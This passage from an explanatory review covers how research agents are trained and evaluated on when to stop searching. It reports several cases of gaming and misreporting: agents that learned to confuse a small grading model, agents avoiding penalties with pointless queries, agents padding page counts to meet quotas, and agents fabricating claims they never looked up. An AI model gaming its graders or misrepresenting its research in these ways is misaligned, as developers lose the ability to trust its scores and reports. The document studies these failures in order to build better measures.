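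Both rules depend on the correct answer, the continuation rule directly and the stopping rule through effectiveness, so the controller works only in training. There it also guides the agent on which passages to open. It is active in 90% of attempts during the first two passes through the training data, then in 50%, 20% and finally none. The agent loses 0.2 points if it ignores a message. After training, the agent works without messages or usefulness scores. It has only its search tool, which shows the title and first sentence of each passage and lets it open the full text.

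With a 7-billion-parameter model, DeepControl answered 47.9% of questions correctly, averaged over seven question sets. That is 9.4 points above the weaker of two versions of Search-R1, an earlier search agent, and 4.8 points above the stronger one. The paper's headline figure is the 9.4-point gain. With a 3-billion-parameter model, DeepControl reached 41.1%, against 32.5% for the stronger version of Search-R1.

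Training the smaller agent without the stop and continue messages reduced its average to 37.4%, and training it without guidance on which passages to open reduced it to 35.0%. Both averages are calculated from the seven published scores because the paper's own averages are slightly too high. The paper's figures for an agent trained with neither are doubtful, since all seven match scores listed for one version or another of Search-R1. A separate comparison gives 32.8% for training without the controller.

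The most direct evidence about stopping comes from a test on the finished 3B agent. After the agent decided to answer, the team either made it search once more or removed its last search, then had it answer again.

| Question set | Agent's own stop | One more search | Last search removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 53.3% | 51.8% | 40.1% |
| HotpotQA | 40.2% | 38.1% | 29.4% |

On average, the agent's last search helped a great deal, and one more did slight harm. Compared with an agent trained without control, it also made fewer searches on Natural Questions (1.6 vs. 2.0) and more on HotpotQA (2.4 vs. 1.8), where questions need several facts. The test can still miss some premature stops because it adds only one search, and sometimes two more searches would help only in combination.

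Xiong and colleagues also tried a version that doesn't need the correct answer. It scores a search by how much the results change the model's probabilities for the candidate answers and how much they reduce its uncertainty. This version reached 37.3%, a gain over Search-R1 about half as large as the original version's. But a search that returns a misleading page and makes the model sure of a wrong answer would also score well.

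The controller increased the time for 1,000 training steps from 3.6 to 4.7 days. When GRPO replaced PPO as the training algorithm, the agent began to write invalid search commands and its average fell to 27.9%.

### Rewarding exploration before the task

An agent can also lack evidence because it never looked around before committing to an approach. *Look Before You Leap* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied this in three text-based worlds involving household chores, science experiments and crafting. Software lists the places, objects and possible actions in each world, and coverage is the share of these that the agent discovers.

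The researchers first gave agents up to 100 steps to explore without a task. Training that rewarded only finished tasks had reduced average coverage from 28.5% to 18.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 22.2% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. In one household, the task-trained agent wrote "done" at its first step, while an agent trained to explore continued for 49 steps and covered 87% of the list. The early "done" suggests that rewarding finished tasks had not taught the agent to investigate, though it isn't premature output, because neither agent had anything to deliver.

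Ye and colleagues then mixed two kinds of training attempt in a five-to-one ratio, rewarding the first kind for completing a task and the second for coverage. They tested each agent with and without a period of exploration before the task. The table shows average success across the three worlds.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, task at once | Qwen2.5-7B, explore first | Qwen3-4B, task at once | Qwen3-4B, explore first |
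|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.9% | 24.2% | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 68.4% | 67.4% | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 39.0% | 43.1% | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Both | 70.9% | 73.1% | 77.2% | 79.5% |

Extra steps did not help an agent that had not learned to use them. Poor exploration could even hurt, because it filled the agent's context with incomplete notes. Another model's success fell when it had to work from notes gathered in only ten steps, even if the agent that gathered them had received the mixed training.

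The balance between task and exploration training also matters. On household tasks, Qwen3-4B succeeded 84.6% of the time after training on tasks alone, 90.5% with the five-to-one mix, and 60.9% when exploration attempts outnumbered tasks ten to one. Similarly, in DeSA's search stage, agents rewarded only for retrieval became worse at answering.

### Gathering early and submitting later

When a task lets an agent submit an answer, receive feedback and try again, the agent may submit guesses to learn from the user's reaction instead of doing its own research. Yao, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization*, trained agents to gather information in early turns and submit later. Deducting points for every submission had reduced the burden on users but could also lower success, so they used a more selective method.

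The agent first learns from demonstrations in which GPT-4o keeps track of its remaining turns, tests its assumptions and revises them when the evidence contradicts them. Reinforcement learning then deducts 0.002 points whenever the agent submits answers in two consecutive turns. A further deduction discourages it from using up its tokens on reasoning before it has interacted enough.

The team compared the method with UserRL, an earlier way of training such agents, on three puzzles. The results below are for Qwen3-4B.

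| Puzzle | Right first time, UserRL | Right first time, new method | Turns spent submitting, UserRL | Turns spent submitting, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a hidden formula | 24.4% | 26.9% | 37.6% | 21.5% |
| Identify a hidden object or person | 48.8% | 51.2% | 42.5% | 18.7% |
| Explain the twist in a story | 4.2% | 10.6% | 76.2% | 29.2% |

The deductions made the agents submit much less often, but first-time accuracy improved only slightly on two of the puzzles. The effect on accuracy depended on the task. Without the deductions, the agent was right first time more often on the formula puzzle (33.3%) and less often on the object puzzle (39.0%). An agent could also avoid the deduction by making a pointless query between two guesses.

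### Reports and plans

All four methods rely on a score that is hard to obtain for a report. CaRT made 50 diagnoses at every point of a conversation. Doing the same for a 20-step research run would mean writing and grading 1,000 reports. DeepControl's main version needs a short correct answer whose probability it can calculate, and *Look Before You Leap* needs a complete list of what can be discovered. Software can supply that list for a simulated house but not for the web.

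A model could grade the drafts, but the agent might learn to exploit that model's mistakes. In the story puzzle, a small model judged the answers during training and GPT-4o judged them in the final test. Agents trained with UserRL learned to write long answers that confused the small model, and earned only 15% of their training reward under GPT-4o. Yao and colleagues' agents earned 58% of theirs. In research reports, a similar agent might learn to write whatever makes a draft look well supported.

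CaRT also requires a single exchange that changes the outcome, and many plans have none. Checking all eight assumptions in the earlier example raises the plan's chance of working by 49 percentage points, which is still below CaRT's 50-point threshold. The last check adds only about 8 points. With 50 scored attempts before and after it, chance alone would typically shift the measured difference by about 6 points, so a lower threshold would produce many wrong labels.

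A more practical approach would be to build pairs of examples for individual questions within a plan. For the office plan, one example would contain the help page that states the export cap and be labelled "terminate" for that question. The other would contain an equally long article on file migration and be labelled "continue". The agent could then learn that the article doesn't answer the question, and no one would have to grade the whole plan. None of the four teams tested this, and it would only teach the agent to judge evidence for questions it already has. To learn which questions a plan depends on, the agent would also need examples in which a question is missing, written by people who know how such projects fail.

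## Measuring how deep the research went

Developers who train an agent to research more, or add a completion check to make it do so, need to measure whether it did. The finished product is weak evidence of how much research the agent did. A fluent model can write a well-organised plan after three searches and lengthen it without learning anything new. A long list of citations can also mislead, because an agent can cite a page after seeing only an excerpt, or cite one that doesn't support the claim. Even a correct answer may come from memory, and graders who see only the report can't detect this.

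### Right answers without research

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a paper from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu, examines how much of search agents' success comes from memory. The researchers first gave six models questions from BrowseComp and three other tests, without any tools. Each model had four attempts at each question, which counted as answered if any attempt was right.

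MiniMax M2.5 answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions this way, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered 20.4%. With search tools, they reached similar scores of 73.0% and 69.8%, but searching added 49 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and only 29 for MiniMax M2.5. Counting a question as answered after one success in four attempts is generous, since a model with a 14% chance on each independent attempt would also reach 44.5%. Still, some of the single-turn accuracy in the first section's BrowseComp results may have come from memory.

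The researchers then restored the search tool but removed every document that supported the right answer from its index, leaving only irrelevant or superficially relevant ones. Average accuracy was 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without tools, and every model did worse than it had without searching. MiniMax M2.5 fell from 44.5% to 8.0%.

They conclude that agents use search largely to confirm their own guesses, and struggle when they find no confirmation. The prompts suggest another explanation. The prompt without tools told models to make their best guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt told them to avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that found no support and declined to answer would have been following its instructions, but would be scored as wrong. The comparison would be fairer if both prompts gave the same instruction about guessing.

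A separate measure comes from the traces, where supporting evidence counted as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within three rounds of its retrieval. By this standard, four models used the evidence they had found only 24.7–32.2% of the time. The true rate may be higher, because an agent can draw on a document without mentioning it or return to it after three rounds. More than half of all queries were based on information that had first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result.

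The team commissioned 335 questions that each depend on at least one fact published in the previous 90 days, so that models could not answer from memory. Annotators wrote them from records of news, films, games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, avoiding widely reported events. Reviewers removed a question if older pages contained the answer, if it had a second valid answer, or if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes. Without tools, every model scored below 2%. The table shows accuracy with search for six of the eleven models, averaged over four attempts.

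| Model | BrowseComp | Questions on recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% |

Accuracy fell for all eleven models, by 14–36 points and by 29 on average. The paper's summary gives a drop of roughly 25–40 points, which doesn't match its results. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the eleven but did better than GLM 5.1 on the recent facts, so a model's rank on an older test can be a poor measure of how well it searches.

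People who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. This suggests the new questions are no harder, and that the models lost points because they could no longer rely on memory. But all the agents used one search service, which may cover recent and obscure pages less well than older ones. The questions will also become less useful as newer models learn the facts in them. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) tries to solve this by having agents write the questions, 400 in English and 400 in Chinese, and replace those whose facts have become too familiar.

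On BrowseComp, the agents finished many questions in very few turns, but these short runs largely disappeared on the questions about recent facts. A short run can therefore mean that the model remembered the correct answer and quickly confirmed it, so length alone doesn't show that the agent stopped too early.

### Searches, pages and budget

The simplest measure of depth is the number of searches an agent made or pages it opened. The harness can count both, but neither count shows whether the agent looked for the right things or used what it found. An agent can also pad both counts, for example when a prompt sets a minimum.

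In *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three models write and then revise reports on 50 research tasks. When the revision request gave no information about a report's weaknesses, all three models did more research than the first time, and their average scores out of 100 changed by +2.4, +0.1 and −0.5. In a different part of the study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash visited 369 different pages for one revision, down from 631 for the previous one, yet its score rose from 65.4 to 69.4.

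The share of the budget used is slightly more informative, because it shows whether the agent had room for more research, though not whether more research would have helped. The share also depends on the size of the budget. An agent that makes eight searches uses 80% of a limit of ten but only 8% of a limit of a hundred. An agent can also raise the figure by polishing its draft or repeating failed experiments. The research agent that spent its entire $3,000 still produced a flawed paper.

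### Coverage of needed facts

Coverage is the percentage of facts on a reference list of needed facts that appear in the deliverable. If the list for the office plan held the answers to the completion check's five questions, a plan with two of those answers would have 40% coverage.

Coverage can reveal a question the agent never investigated, which a count of searches cannot do. But it misses any fact the list's writer didn't think of, and it gives full credit for facts the agent remembered rather than looked up. An agent can also mention everything that might be on the list without using it, as in a plan that quotes the export cap but keeps the one-weekend timetable.

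In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025), the AI Agent Team at OPPO, a Chinese phone maker, graded reports with checklists. The team had experts add detailed requirements to 100 research tasks and write a total of 419 checklist items. A model could satisfy some of these items from memory. For example, one requires the report to define the parts of a psychological trait and discuss how researchers measure it.

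MiroFlow, an open agent framework, had the highest pass rate on the checklists, 72.2%, but its citation accuracy was only 22.7%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research passed 63.0% of the items and had a citation accuracy of 57.1%. High coverage therefore doesn't guarantee that the sources support the report.

The OPPO team also classified the failures in about 1,000 reports. Five language models proposed categories, and experts helped reduce them to 14. One category, "insufficient external information acquisition", covers cases where agents rely on internal knowledge or assumptions instead of gathering the information they need. It made up 16.3% of all failures, second only to fabrication at 19.0%. In one example, the task required a review of research on gene transfer between species, including findings from 2016 to 2025, but most of the agent's sources dated from 2015 or earlier.

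The 16.3% is a share of failures, not of reports, so it doesn't measure how often agents researched too little. It also depends on fine distinctions, since an outdated list of sources could mean that the agent never searched for newer work or that it found newer work and ignored it. Experts and a language model agreed well on whether a failure concerned reasoning, retrieval or writing, but their agreement was measured only for these three broad groups. Insufficient searching and fabrication tended to occur together, as one would expect if agents invent what they haven't looked up, though the correlation doesn't establish that they do.

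### Support in the pages the agent read

A stronger measure is whether each claim in the deliverable is supported by a page the agent read during the run. The one-weekend timetable and a true fact recalled from memory would both fail, so the measure separates research from recall. It requires the trace, since a link in the report doesn't show that the agent opened the page.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, audited whole traces in this way. They divided each user's request into separate requirements, and each trace into individual actions and claims. Language models then compared the claims with the retrieved documents. The audit labels a claim as fabricated if nothing the agent retrieved supports it, and as misattributed if the cited page doesn't support it but another retrieved page does. It also counts the requirements that none of the agent's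 actions addressed. These are the results for six research agents on 100 requests:

| Agent | Fabricated claims | Misattributed claims | Requirements not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 11.0% | 11.0% | 18.8% |
| OpenAI | 14.6% | 7.5% | 4.2% |
| Perplexity | 9.8% | 12.2% | 18.4% |
| Qwen | 11.5% | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Grok | 15.1% | 12.6% | Not visible |
| Salesforce | 10.6% | 21.4% | 28.5% |

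The Salesforce agent fabricated relatively little but left more than a quarter of the requirements unaddressed. OpenAI's agent fabricated more but left fewer requirements unaddressed. An agent can make its claims look well supported by investigating less and claiming less, and a report with one sourced sentence would have perfect support. The last column partly corrects for this, but it is lenient, because a single relevant action is enough for a requirement to count as addressed. It also covers only what the user asked for, so if the office manager never mentions shared links, the audit won't show that the agent ignored them.

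Zhan and colleagues also found that agents used much less of the material they retrieved late in a run, even when its relevance improved. They interpret this as the agents settling too early on the first evidence they found. Some of the later material may have repeated what the agents already had, in which case ignoring it was harmless.

Fifty of the requests had short answers, which allows a comparison with ordinary scoring. Half of these questions were answerable, and the researchers had altered the other half so that no answer existed. The Salesforce agent ranked first in overall accuracy, at 40%, although it got none of the answerable questions right. Its whole score came from declining to answer 80% of the unanswerable ones.

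The audit's error rates do not describe everyday use, since the researchers chose 75 of the 100 requests because two other agents had done especially badly on them. For the commercial agents, the researchers had to reconstruct traces from what each company's website displays, so a supported claim can look fabricated if the agent read a page that the website doesn't show. The checking was fairly reliable, with 95.2% and 87.3% accuracy on two standard fact-checking tests.

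### Forced continuation

None of these measures shows directly whether the agent should have kept going. Forced continuation does, by producing the deliverable the agent would have written after more research:

1. Let the agent work until it delivers, then save the deliverable and the state of the run.
2. Restart the agent from that state and require a fixed amount of further research, such as 20 more searches, followed by a revised deliverable.
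3. Give both versions to graders in random order, without telling them which is which.
4. Have the graders decide whether the revised version is materially better, materially worse or about the same.

The graders need to know the subject or have time to check the facts. Otherwise, they may choose the version that reads better. The test in the training section, which required an agent to search once more before answering, was a small version of this procedure for short questions.

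Suppose a developer applies the test to 100 runs. Further research improves 27 deliverables, worsens 7 and makes no material difference to 66. The 95% margin of error for the 27% is:

1.96 × √(0.27 × 0.73 / 100) ≈ 0.087

The margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 36%. Halving the margin would take 400 runs. The net gain, 27 minus 7, is 20 points, with a margin of about 11. If the further research costs $2 per run, the developer pays $200 for 27 improvements, or about $7.40 each, and also gets seven worse deliverables. On average, the agent stopped too early if the improvements are worth both the money and the harm to those seven.

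Some of the 27 improvements may come from rewriting rather than more research. A second draft gives the agent another chance to fix a calculation, reorganise a section or use a page it had already read. To separate the two effects, the developer needs a control run that restarts from the same saved state with the same token allowance but no search tools.

If 15 of the 100 control runs improve, rewriting could explain more than half of the 27 improvements, leaving 12 percentage points that research could explain. If the two sets of runs are treated as separate samples, the margin of error on that difference is about 11 points, so 100 runs would barely be enough to detect it. A more sensitive design has graders compare the researched revision directly with the rewritten one from the same run.

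The 66 deliverables may have stayed unchanged because the agent used its extra searches badly, not because it already had enough evidence. The study by Sabharwal and colleagues suggests that this happens. Unguided revisions barely changed the scores, but the same three models gained 15.4, 11.4 and 8.2 points when feedback directed them to gaps in their research. The agents could find much of the missing material once they had some idea where to look. The feedback came from a model that had seen which grading criteria each report met and failed, so these gains overstate what the agents could have achieved alone.

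The study had no control without search, but the gains fit research better than rewriting, because scores for breadth and depth rose by 16–30 points while scores for presentation changed by between −4 and +4. The system rewrote the whole report each time, and after its second guided revision GPT-4.1 no longer met 24% of the criteria it had previously met, and its overall score fell by 5 points. In a forced-continuation test, it is safer to have the agent edit the saved deliverable, because material lost in a full rewrite may cancel out the benefit of new evidence.

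An agent could defeat the test by repeating its old searches in the continuation and changing nothing, which would make its first decision to stop look sound. Having a different agent do the further research prevents this, but the result then also depends on how much better or worse that agent searches.

### Judging a plan apart from its evidence

Forced continuation is expensive, so developers often ask a language model to judge an agent's plan directly. *What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang et al., 2025) describes a set of such judges, developed mainly at the data company Snowflake. GPA stands for Goal-Plan-Action. One judge extracts the plan from the trace and rates its quality separately from how well the agent carried it out. By its definition, the best plan divides the goal into the fewest workable steps, chooses the most suitable tool for each, and has the right level of detail.

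None of these criteria concerns evidence. The one-weekend office plan could satisfy all of them, because its steps are sensible and well ordered. The judge might mark it down if its underlying model happened to have learned that storage providers cap exports, but it would then be relying on memory, as the agent did. The preference for few steps could even count against a plan that included a check of the export limit.

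The judge's test also covered too few planning errors to show how it would handle plans that lack research. Jia and colleagues tried it on 59 traces from an agent that answers general research questions. The plans in those traces were the agent's own plans for finding an answer. The judge caught 10 of the 14 planning errors that experts had marked. Its precision of 37% implies that it reported 27 errors, 17 of which the experts had not marked, although the experts had missed some real errors.

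This judge's scores varied more between repeated runs than those of the five other judges. Automatically rewriting its prompt raised agreement between runs from 0.63 to 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the judge could still approve every unresearched plan. Another judge checks whether each step follows from what came before in the trace. It caught 83% of the errors in its category and is better suited to detecting unsupported assumptions.

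A developer could test the plan-quality judge with two copies of the office plan that differ only in the length of the transfer, one weekend or 35 days. If both receive the same score, the judge cannot detect the missing research. To detect it, the judge would need the trace as well as the plan, and an instruction to find the page that supports each assumption.

### Measures as targets

A measure can stop working once agents have a reason to raise it. Suppose half of an agent's runs open at least ten pages, and 80% of those find the decisive fact, compared with 30% of the runs that open fewer. Opening ten pages is then a useful sign of thorough research. If the developer makes ten pages a quota, and the agent meets it by opening irrelevant pages in its shorter runs, every run reaches ten pages but the share that find the fact stays at 55%. The count no longer distinguishes thorough runs from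 shallow ones, and opening the irrelevant pages uses extra compute.

Training can have the same effect without anyone setting a quota, because it reinforces whatever raises the score. Earlier examples include the agent that got steadily better at retrieving answers but worse at giving them, and the puzzle-solving agents that learned to confuse the small model grading them. An agent rewarded for citing pages it has read might learn to write only sentences that are easy to source, and one rewarded for coverage might learn to list every fact that could be relevant.

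Measuring coverage and claim support together limits gaming, because an agent that claims less to improve support lowers its coverage, and one that claims everything to improve coverage lowers its support. The deliverable should have to reach a minimum on both, since an average would give the same 60% to a report with perfect support and 20% coverage as to one with 60% on each. The reference lists should stay hidden from the agent and change regularly, and some should depend on facts too recent to be in the model's training data.

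Searches and spending are still worth recording to detect over-search and find runs that need a closer look, but the developer should not reward the agent for increasing them. The developer can also apply forced continuation, with its control run, to a random sample of tasks and keep the results out of training. If coverage and support scores keep rising but further research still improves as many deliverables in the sample as before, the agent has probably learned to satisfy the measures without getting better at deciding when to stop.
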